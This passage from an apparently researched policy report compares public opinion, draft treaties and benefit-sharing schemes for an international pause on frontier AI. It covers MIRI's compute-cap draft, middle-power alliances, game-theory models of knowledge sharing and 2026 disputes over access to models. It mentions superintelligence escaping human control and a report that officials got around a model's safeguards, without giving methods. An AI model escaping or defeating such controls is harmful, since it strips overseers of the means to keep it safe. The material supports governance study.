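| Canada | 9% excited, the lowest in Pew's survey | Yes |
| Britain | 51% for a pause, the highest of six | No |
| Germany | 45% for a pause, the lowest of six | Yes |
| Israel | 29% excited, the highest in Pew's survey | No |
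| South Korea | 22% excited | No |
| Sweden | 22% excited | No |
| Nigeria | 20% excited | No |
| Singapore | Among the most optimistic in Ipsos's survey | Yes |

Eight of the 25 countries in Pew's survey (32%) signed at launch. Among the five countries with the most worried publics, only Australia signed, and none of the four with the most excited publics did. Seven of the remaining 16 (44%) signed, so countries in the middle of the ranking signed at a higher rate than those at either end. With so few cases this could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that voters' fear leads governments to sign.

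Britain and Germany contradict that idea most clearly. The 5.7-point difference between them on a pause is larger than sampling error would normally produce, yet the government of the less worried public signed. The other four countries fall between these two, and their figures are too close to rank with much confidence.

Singapore's public was optimistic about AI, and its government signed. Its prime minister said AI held "tremendous promise" but must stay under human control, The Straits Times reported. Both positions make sense for a state that wants to use foreign models widely, because testing could make them safer to adopt. In Nigeria, by contrast, the public's fairly hopeful view of AI is consistent with the government's hostility to restrictions.

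The European Union complicates the comparison because the Commission's president signed the Call, which gave Italians and Greeks some representation even though their own governments were absent. The Commission also shows how a government can respond to public fear without giving up its ambitions. According to Magyar Nemzet, Ursula von der Leyen was open to calls to limit development and invited the leading laboratories to talks, while the EU spent billions on supercomputers to catch up with the United States and China.

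Signing the Call is a poor measure of a government's policy. The Call does not ask for a pause, so a government could sign it even if its public opposed a pause, or refuse even if its public wanted strict rules. Pew did its interviews in spring 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and opinion may have changed since. Even if public opinion closely matched which governments signed, that would not show whether governments were following their voters or voters were repeating what their leaders said.

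Governments can also more easily ignore a worry that does not decide elections. In a June 2026 Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third ranked AI development among their biggest concerns for the next five years (GZERO Media, 2026). That put AI ahead of immigration and energy security, so politicians have some reason to pay attention. But most respondents did not rank it that highly, and a worried voter may still choose a party for its policy on prices or health care.

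Public First's June survey included India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, but in September it asked only people in rich Western countries about a pause. Pew's 25 countries include three in sub-Saharan Africa and none that the World Bank classes as low-income. The governments that say poor countries would lose too much by slowing AI down are speaking for people whose views on a pause these surveys did not measure.

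## Draft treaties to halt AI and what they ask of other states

A treaty to pause AI has to settle who would inspect the data centres, who could forbid a training run and when the pause would end, which a poll question can leave out. Governments have not negotiated such a treaty, but researchers have written drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of computation.

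The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has since produced a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues expect that such a system, built with present methods, could cause human extinction. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that no government is ready to sign the agreement.

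### What MIRI's draft forbids

The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations (FLOP) they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden |

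GPT-4 used about 20 times as much computation as this ceiling allows. Of the four national models compared earlier, the French, Emirati and South Korean ones would have been illegal. India's Sarvam 105B falls just under the limit, but the trillion-parameter model Sarvam plans next would probably use about four times the permitted amount. The draft sets the ceiling so low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins.

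States would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Each state would have 120 days to find, gather and register its clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models. Inspectors would use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared jobs to check how the chips were being used, and would have chips switched off if they could not verify their use. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

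The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a third of its previous level each year, so a fixed limit on computation would gradually stop working. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

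The draft's research rules could hurt a lagging state more than the ceiling would. They would stop the kind of research that made DeepSeek's training efficient, and DeepSeek showed that countries short of chips have the most to gain from such research.

### What the leaders would keep

The draft would set a common limit on computation for new models but let companies keep running the models they had already finished. xAI could still sell access to Grok 4, which used about 500 times the computation that new models would be allowed. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ operations in mid-2025. Many are open-weight, so any country could keep using them, but the strongest closed models would stay with their owners.

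The old models would become outdated, since the limit on further training allows only modest updates. But nobody could lawfully build a better general-purpose model, so the old ones would remain the best available for as long as the agreement lasted.

Part of this advantage rests on an assumption that is now out of date. In August 2025 the MIRI team judged that existing models could do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so the draft limits training but puts few limits on how models are used. The team warned that controls would also have to cover use if companies trained a model that could substantially automate AI development. A year later Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. A version written now would probably have to restrict how the leading companies run their best models. That would be harder for inspectors to check, but it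 would remove some of the leaders' advantage.

Lagging states would get better access to chips. Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, which is more than Malaysia or Brazil has under the American rule of November 2026. But every transfer of chip-making machines would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing, and the two could also cap the world's yearly chip production. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, while a chip factory gives a country its own supply for much longer. The controls on manufacturing could therefore fix countries' ranks more firmly than the limits on training.

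### Who would decide

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They would decide by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, in any member state, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. The developer would have to show the technical staff its code and data, and the staff would pass everything they learned to the two governments. The draft includes confidentiality rules, but an Indian company could still reasonably worry about revealing its methods to the governments of its largest competitors.

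The other members could:

- ask for an inspection of a suspicious site
- suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years
- send a representative to the division that defines restricted research

None of these gives a state a binding vote on the council's decisions. An amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed to it, so the United States and China could change every member's duties without asking the rest. The NPT, the model for several of the draft's articles, applies an amendment only to states that ratify it. Surprise inspections also need the council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites, but Kenya could not.

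In other ways the draft is fairer than the NPT. It would put American and Chinese data centres under the same ceiling and continuous inspection as everyone else's, although military sites could get lighter checks. Council members would also fund the regular budget.

### The authors' replies to the charge of hierarchy

Scher and colleagues defend their unequal council by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI today, and that no agreement could work without the United States and China. A small council could also respond faster as the technology changed. The leading states would give something up too, since the agreement would end the United States' technological lead. Scher and colleagues leave open which other states might join the council, and expect candidates to bargain for seats.

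Their best argument is for binding the followers too. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but no one else was bound, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Lagging states would find a limit on only the leaders most attractive, but it would protect the world only until one of those states reached the frontier and kept going.

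That justifies applying the ceiling to everyone, but it doesn't justify denying everyone else a vote on where the ceiling is set. Speed is a weak reason to exclude them, because the draft already lets the head of the technical staff change the limits at once for 30 days in an emergency. A wider group of states could vote on permanent changes without delaying these emergency ones.

A related objection to the draft is that monitoring chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. The drafters reply that, on the present course, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence. A government such as Kenya's may agree that this would be worse and still prefer a treaty that gives it a say.

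### States that stay out or leave

Members would not supply AI chips or chip-making machines to countries outside the agreement. In a separate post about non-members, MIRI also proposes that members ban imports of non-members' AI services. In the same post, MIRI acknowledges that small countries may hesitate to join because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies, and suggests that richer members share the cost.

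If credible evidence showed that a state was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, destroy its data centres. Other members would promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avert war by giving frightened governments alternatives to a sudden attack. On paper the clause applies to every state, but no small country could realistically destroy a data centre in the United States.

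A member could leave with 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. Joining would therefore be a bigger decision for South Korea than for a country with hardly any chips, because South Korea would have to give up much of an important industry to leave.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

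Suppose the leader's largest training run used 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the follower's used 10²⁵, so the follower is 50 times behind. Both can multiply their training computation by five each year. If a treaty fixes the ceiling at 5 × 10²⁶, the leader stops there and the follower arrives after

ln 50 ÷ ln 5 = 3.91 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 2.4 years.

The table compares the two countries' largest training runs after two years under different rules.

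| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.25 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times |
| Ceiling at 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2 times |
| Everyone halts in place | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 50 times |
| MIRI's draft | Old model at 5 × 10²⁶, new ones up to 10²⁴ | Old model at 10²⁵, new ones up to 10²⁴ | 50 times between old models, none between new ones at the limit |

A halt leaves the follower in the same relative position as an unlimited race in which both sides grow equally fast. The follower therefore loses relative rank under a halt only if it had expected to grow faster than the leader.

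The 2.4-year estimate also assumes that the follower can pay for its growth. If its training computation only doubled each year, it would need 5.6 years. The ceiling would allow India to catch up but would not provide the chips. The last training run would take about 160,000 H100s operating for three months at 40% of their top speed, more than four times as many as India has subsidised.

Equal training computation would not make the two countries equal either. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a given amount of computation would go about 14 times further by the time the follower reached the ceiling. The leader could retrain its models with the same improvements, or with better ones it had kept secret. It might also have better data, because its companies have more users and can pay more experts to write training examples. MIRI's draft would slow the improvement in algorithms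 by restricting research, but the United States would still have most of the world's chips and could run many more copies of the models it had kept.

### A treaty without the superpowers

MIRI's plan depends on Washington and Beijing. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, a paper by other researchers, considers what middle powers could do if neither government would halt AI development. It argues that these countries have little chance of winning a race to superintelligence and cannot individually force a superpower to stop, which leaves them with the "Vassal's Wager." In this strategy, a state allies itself with one superpower and hopes that the superpower wins and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

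The wager succeeds only if the patron builds advanced AI first, keeps control of it and avoids a devastating war. If a government put the chance of the first at 50%, the second, given the first, at 80%, and the third, given both, at 90%, the chance of all three would be only 36%. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if its patron mistreated it.

Chatham House views alignment with a leading AI power more favorably, calling the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state" because it bargained for access to American models. But the UAE bargained with money and energy, and a country with superintelligence might need neither. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether one country would gain a permanent, overwhelming lead. The middle-power researchers think automating AI research would produce such a lead. If other countries could keep copying the leader's advances, as they do now,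 an ally would retain more bargaining power.

Their alternative is a binding agreement that middle powers would start themselves. As *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* describes it, the treaty would work as follows:

1. Countries sign, but nothing takes effect until the members have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people.
2. Members stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services.
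3. If an outsider does more dangerous AI research, all members raise the penalties together, from targeted sanctions to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence.
4. Joining becomes more attractive as the group grows, until the superpowers find it better to join than to race.

Outside states could avoid the penalties by joining a system of limits and inspections. For this system, the researchers suggest using the articles on training, chips and research in MIRI's draft treaty.

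The activation rule means that no country has to confront the United States alone, and it would also give populous poorer countries some leverage. By rough current figures, the 20 states that signed the Nordic Call at its launch have about 15% of world output but 6% of the population. The European Union and India would together just pass both thresholds. Without India, the EU would need several countries as large as Indonesia, Nigeria or Pakistan. These governments could refuse to sign until the text gave them the votes and access they wanted. But India has said it sees no reason to pause its own research, and Nigeria has been among the states most hostile to restrictions.

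The import restrictions would be the hardest part for members to accept, because at the start they would limit members' own access to the best models. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere might gain customers, but the ceiling would stop them from building models comparable to the best ones. In the earlier test, G (the growth forgone) would be large from the first day, while the fall in the chance of disaster would depend on whether the superpowers gave in.

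This is doubtful, because this treaty, unlike the ozone one, would start without the biggest producers. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan could withhold machines, memory and chips, but that might delay a superpower for only a few years while it built its own supply chain. The United States could also threaten or reward members one at a time. The researchers say timing is critical, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was near might accept even complete economic isolation.

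### Access first, then a slowdown

The research group Forethought suggests almost the opposite use of the same leverage. It advises rich democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, to support the United States against China and insist in return on access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. It says they should host data centres, use the models widely and invest in the companies that make them, so that cutting them off would be costly for the United States. They should also be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China if Washington refuses.

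Forethought proposes that middle powers demand a pause or slowdown if the United States still seems about to dominate everyone. It thinks Washington might refuse, and it regards a pause as a stopgap in any case. It therefore proposes that they also demand that any superintelligence be built to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Forethought concedes that this might require an irreversible transfer of power to AI and would be very hard to verify.

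The two halves of the plan conflict. A country that buys American AI, invests in it and hosts its data centres helps to fund the race it may later want to slow, and gives its own hospitals and businesses reasons to oppose a slowdown. But the plan is closer than the treaty to what these governments already do, and they would keep their access to American AI if the demand for a pause failed. Kenya and Bangladesh would gain little from the plan because they have no chipmaking machines to withhold.

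Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that middle powers should not expect to enforce a pause, but can draft rules that rivals would not propose to each other. He prefers rules that each side has reason to follow whatever the other does, such as human control over lethal weapons. These would be easier to agree on, but his main examples would not limit training at the frontier.

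### When would the limits end?

A state that would accept being behind for five years may refuse to be behind for fifty, so how an agreement ends matters as much as the ceiling. MIRI's draft has no end date, and the halt could last for decades. In their discussion, Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of making AI systems safe and a single AI project under global monitoring, but the fifteen articles don't contain these conditions. Under the articles, either the United States or China could keep the ceiling in place by refusing to change it. The two could also agree to raise it and start racing again, and no other member could stop them.

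Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveyed defines success and ends when it is achieved. Most instead set out how an unhappy member may leave. He recommends that an AI agreement last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

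Lagging members would keep some leverage, because the limits would lapse unless they agreed to continue them. Finke also mentions a version in which only a chosen group of members would have to agree. That would make decisions easier, but a country left out of the group would lose its leverage.

Finke's exit clause is less reassuring for countries that are catching up. He assumes that NATO's members and China have signed, while some weaker states have not. Members could leave with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest data-centre construction has taken so far. He chose that period so that the signatories could stay ahead if an outsider acquired enough chips to match them. A country like India could thus develop models for years and reach the ceiling lawfully, and the leaders could then abandon the limit because it had caught up.

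A fixed end date would not close the gap either. If every state stopped at its current level for five years and then resumed at the same rate, the follower in the example would still be 50 times behind. A ceiling above the follower's current level would let it keep advancing during those years, provided it could get the chips.

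## What shared benefits could change

The draft treaties would take much from lagging states and offer little in return beyond easier chip purchases and help with inspection costs. Other researchers have worked on larger offers. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) define benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to the gains from AI. Its advocates usually want at least one of three things: growth in poorer countries, more technological independence for those countries, or an advantage for the leading states, such as partners for export controls.

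These aims can conflict because a leader that shares AI to gain influence will prefer benefits it can withdraw, and those won't meet the needs of a country that wants independence.

### Six things a leader could offer

Dennis and colleagues group the options for sharing benefits into resources for building AI, access to finished systems and a share of the money. The table lists two of those resources, computing power and knowledge, separately. It also adds votes in the institution that sets the rules and the ability to test models, since both matter to a state deciding whether to accept a limit.

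| Offer | Objection it answers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | Lost growth | Dependence on the owner, lost rank |
| Computing power | Some dependence, some lost rank | Need for replacement chips and for good models to run |
| Money or a share of profits | Lost growth | Dependence, lost rank, no say |
| Technical knowledge | Dependence, lost rank | Little growth until the country has chips and engineers |
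| Ability to test models | Dependence on the companies' own safety claims | Lost growth, lost rank, need for access to the models |
| Votes | No say | Lost growth and rank, unless the votes control money or the ceiling |

How much growth a country gets from using a foreign model depends on the assets and skills it already has. Forethought hopes that access alone might keep middle powers economically relevant. Companies that invent a general-purpose technology often capture only a small part of its value, and much of the rest goes to the owners of factories, expertise and customer relationships, most of which are outside the United States. This argument fits Germany better than Bangladesh. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) reports that about a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. UNDP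 recommends shared regional computing and data, which could also give small countries more bargaining power.

A benefit can win a country's support only if the country would not get it anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were already available in most countries, so a promise of ordinary access adds little. A leading state could gain leverage by threatening to cut off existing access, but that is coercion, which they list among the dangers of benefit-sharing.

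Profit-sharing has a different weakness. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) gives the Windfall Clause as an example of deliberate sharing. Under this proposal, an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. A pause would make such profits less likely, so the clause is a poor reward for accepting one.

### Chips for Peace and a chip treaty

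The best-known proposal to trade benefits for restraint takes its name from President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggests that the United States and its democratic allies lead an agreement with three commitments:

1. Members regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard.
2. The states that gain most from AI share its benefits, especially with members in the global South.
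3. Members keep advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and high-risk models from states outside the agreement.

The third commitment makes the agreement enforceable because the United States and its allies account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the safety rules could lose access to both chips and models.

O'Keefe wants recipients to lead the design of the benefits. They could choose from subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He admits that nobody yet knows what package would be attractive and fair, and that arms-control bodies have often been short of money. In 2026 the proposal also lacks its intended sponsor because the American government opposes global rules for AI.

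*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips, so access to chips would be the main reward for certification. The United States and its allies could then train frontier models in a joint project. Kenya, for example, could earn a certificate and buy chips, but it could join the project only if the allies invited it. Access to chips would also matter most to countries with the money and data centres to use them, and these are not the poorest countries.

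Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk projects, such as digital infrastructure and AI applications for health or farming, while governments discuss larger bargains. If a country gets this help whatever it decides about limits, the help can't be traded for its support, but it may make later promises easier to believe.

### What a promise has to be worth

The earlier test, applied here to invented numbers, shows how the size of a promise and its credibility combine. Suppose a limit reduces the risk of disaster by an amount worth 2 to each of two states and lowers each state's growth by an amount worth 1. State A has no AI programme, but State B has one and would also lose catch-up prospects worth 3.

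| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | +2 | +2 |
| Growth forgone | −1 | −1 |
| Catch-up prospects lost | 0 | −3 |
| **Total with no promise** | **+1** | **−2** |
| Total with a promise worth 4 that is 50% credible | +3 | 0 |
| Total with a promise worth 4 that is 75% credible | +4 | +1 |

State A supports the limit without any promised benefit. State B opposes it without one, is indifferent if it thinks the benefit has a 50% chance of arriving, and supports the limit at 75%. B's break-even probability is its shortfall divided by the value of the promised benefit, here 2 ÷ 4. It would fall to 25% for a benefit worth 8, and a benefit worth less than 2 would not win B's support even if it were certain.

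Even a small yearly chance that the leader will break its promise adds up over time. Suppose the promise delivers benefits worth 0.4 a year for ten years, and each year there is a 13% chance that the leader stops delivering them for good. The expected total is about 2, the same as for a promise worth 4 that is 50% credible. If the yearly chance is 5%, credibility rises to about 76%. A ten-year promise from Washington would have to last through at least two presidential elections.

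In the example, a leader that wanted only to buy support would pay B and not A, even if A were much poorer. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund largely avoided this by covering the agreed costs of developing countries in general, including those that had joined the treaty before the fund existed.

### Britain's lost and recovered access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government agency founded in 2023, tests advanced models before release under voluntary arrangements with the companies. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

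Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the American government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cited Politico. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, although AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

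The block lasted only a few weeks. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relayed the first report of the reversal on 11 October, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced it the next day. He said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

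Washington broke no treaty and had asked for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But Britain, a close ally with the best-funded institute of its kind, still needed ministers to lobby for something it had been receiving for years, and Kenya would have much less to bargain with.

The June order that took Anthropic's latest models offline was harsher. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. The models had been on sale for only a few days. According to Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, while Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models had similar ones. AISI had helped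 test Fable 5 before its launch, but the order still applied to British users.

### Why a leader might go on sharing

A leader's promise to share is more credible if breaking it would hurt the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, uses game theory to model when a leader would keep sharing knowledge so that a follower stays out of a race.

The game has two players, each with a stock of AI knowledge, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. Each round goes as follows:

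1. Both players choose whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, and it may cause an accident that harms both players.
2. If either player's knowledge reaches an unknown threshold, that player has "transformative AI" and the race ends. The winner then gains something in every later round and the loser loses something.
3. If nobody has reached the threshold, the player with more knowledge decides how much of it to share.

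Under the deal, the follower stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one. A leader with 12 discoveries and a follower with 10 might go to 13 and 11, so the gap stays at two. If the leader stops sharing or the follower starts researching, the deal ends for good and both are free to race.

The leader loses something by sharing its discoveries. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per round to a leader that keeps it to itself, but only 0.45 to each player once both have it. The leader therefore gives up 0.45 per round for each discovery it shares, and will share only if avoiding a race is worth more.

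In that example the deal works only when the gap is exactly two discoveries. At a gap of one, the follower would rather race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader stops sharing because the follower is no longer much of a threat. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the stakes of winning are high and ordinary AI advances are valuable enough that even a distant follower would keep researching. If ordinary advances are worth less, a large gap prevents a race even without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no deal holds at any gap.

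A deal to stop the follower's research can hold if the leader shares knowledge but fail if the leader only pays cash. Under a cash deal, the gap between them grows and the follower's threat to resume the race weakens, until the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can see this coming and would restart its research before then, so the leader would stop paying earlier still, and by the same reasoning the deal fails from the start. This happens when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far away. For other combinations of pace and distance, only a cash deal works.

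Stafford and Trager mention access to a model over the internet as another way to compensate a follower without sharing knowledge. This probably has the same weakness as cash, because the follower learns to use AI without getting any closer to building it. A country that closed its own laboratory in exchange for access would have little to threaten the leader with if the leader later cut off that access.

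The deal can work even when inspection is imperfect. In one version of the model, the leader cannot see whether the follower is doing secret research, and in another, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered. Sharing still works in both versions for some parameter values, partly because a follower that already receives free knowledge may not find secret research worthwhile.

The model is less encouraging for lagging states than it first appears, though, because the deal restrains only the follower. The leader keeps researching, reaches transformative AI first and does not share the final discovery, so the follower accepts permanent second place in exchange for shared benefits. The model also assumes that the follower could race. France or South Korea might pose enough of a threat to persuade the leader to share, but Bangladesh does not. Fear of accidents can give a leader a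 reason to share even with a distant follower, but only if that follower would otherwise do risky research. The poorest states would need another source of leverage, such as a large bloc of votes.

### Making a promise harder to withdraw

One remedy is to agree on sharing early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power after AI matches human experts are feasible only if governments work on them before AI greatly speeds up research. A state that does not know whether it will win has a reason to agree that the winner will share, since the agreement protects it if it loses. The United States and Kenya already know which of them is ahead, so this reason no longer applies between them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot be sure which of them will earn the largest profits, so a joint profit-sharing promise by these companies may be easier to get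 now than later, though someone would still have to enforce it.

Another remedy, which Forethought advises, is to put the computing power in the recipient country. France could keep using the chips in a French data centre even if Washington stopped new deliveries. But the June order applied to foreign users wherever they were, so a Paris data centre running Anthropic's latest models would have lost access to them even though it kept its chips. O'Keefe also describes mechanisms built into chips that might let a leading state block certain uses after export. Local chips give the most protection when the country also has its own model, or a downloaded one, to run on them.

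Under escrow, a neutral body would hold something valuable and release it on agreed conditions. Money is the easiest thing to hold this way. If the leaders paid five years of contributions in advance, a new president could not cancel them. Holding models would be harder. The body might keep models one generation old and release them to members if a leader cut off access. This would resemble the deal in *The IAEA Solution*. Stafford and Trager suggest handing over all research up to a certain date as one way to measure what the leader owes. A leader might still refuse, because nobody can recall a model once it has leaked.

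Voting rights can protect the other benefits. Recipients with half the votes on a fund can stop donors from adding new conditions, as they can in the Multilateral Fund. But votes cannot make a leading state join or pay, as developing countries found with Part XI of the seabed treaty.

Forethought also raises a much more extreme remedy for a later stage, "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. These would give Washington a strong reason to keep its promise, but an American government seems unlikely to accept them, and a false alarm could start a war.

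### China's offer to BRICS

A country that turns down an American-led deal may be able to get help with AI from China instead. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed a China-led community for open-source AI that would help members build and use large language models. According to The Indian Express' *China wants to create a BRICS open-source AI ecosystem*, he also proposed a shared cloud platform, and in July he had promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. The Irish Times adds that he offered help with building smart factories.

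The training offer is small, at roughly eight places per country each year if spread evenly over about 130 developing countries. Open-weight models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are worth more than the training.

In the invented example, suppose China offers State B benefits worth 1 if it stays out of the American-led deal. Joining must now be worth a total of 1 for B to break even, so the promise worth 4 must be 75% credible, up from 50%. O'Keefe warned in 2024 that Chips for Peace might have to compete with Chinese aid that came with fewer conditions.

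This effect disappears if a state can accept both offers. Kazakhstan signed the Nordic Call for Control and also belongs to the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a Shanghai-based body whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July, according to ETV Bharat's *Xi Jinping Pushes Open Source AI Plan At BRICS Summit In Delhi* (2026). States would have to choose if an American-led deal required members to give up Chinese systems, as G42 did before Microsoft invested in it.

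China's offer is more credible than American access in one respect, since no government can switch off a model that a user has already downloaded. But China could stop releasing new models, and a country that relied on them could then fall steadily behind. *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026) reported on the day of the speech that Beijing was considering restrictions on its own models. A country that relied on Chinese models would also need chips that China has trouble making in large numbers.

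The other BRICS members have not adopted Xi's plan. The group's joint declaration mentions neither the open-source community nor the cloud platform, which ETV Bharat takes as a sign that India and the UAE have not fully embraced China's vision. Both have reasons to hesitate, since India is paying for its own models and the UAE hosts American ones. China takes over the BRICS chair in 2027 and could propose the plan again.

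Competition between the United States and China could bring lagging states better offers, but those offers might come without limits on AI. Xi's proposal does not require recipients to accept a limit, so Washington would have to offer more to get a country to agree to one. If China also agreed to the limit and helped fund the benefits, that problem would mostly go away.

### Dangerous transfers and the wish for rank

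Sharing AI could spread the danger that a limit is meant to reduce. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that critics have long said this about civil nuclear help. The studies of fuel-cycle assistance partly support them. For AI, the risk depends heavily on what the leader shares. Money and votes add little risk, and a company can monitor how a model is used on its own servers. Chips, downloadable models and training methods are riskier. O'Keefe's main worry about benefit-sharing is that a state could leave the agreement and keep such assets.

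Access to AI that a company can monitor and switch off is safer for the world, but recipients have the least reason to trust it. A downloaded model gives the recipient security but takes away the leader's means of responding if the recipient breaks the agreement. Money paid in advance comes closest to avoiding this trade-off, but a government could take the money and restart its programme, so the agreement would still need inspections.

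The danger of helping another state also depends on which state it is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states use a technology before learning how to make it safe. In the model, if the follower is not very capable, or the rivalry is only moderate, the follower does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Helping Kenya or Chile should therefore add little danger for a long time, but helping a hostile rival draw almost level could be much more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly raises the chance of victory. AI could become such a race if a slightly better model were much better at designing its successor.

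Sharing can also make AI safer. In Stafford and Trager's model, the follower receives technology that the leader has already tested, so it doesn't repeat the leader's accidents. Knowledge about testing and securing models is probably the best thing to share first, because it helps the recipient protect itself but gives it relatively little help in building a stronger system.

Shared benefits are less likely to persuade a government that wants rank for its own sake. If State B valued its chance of catching up at 10 instead of 3, its shortfall would be 9, and a promised benefit worth 4 would not cover it even if B were certain to receive it. A larger benefit might not work either. South Korea, which disqualified Naver over a Chinese component, would probably not accept access to American models as a substitute for a Korean one.

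Such a government may care more about the kind of limit than the payment. If the limit let every country reach today's frontier but go no further, the government would probably value computing power that helped it get there more than cash.
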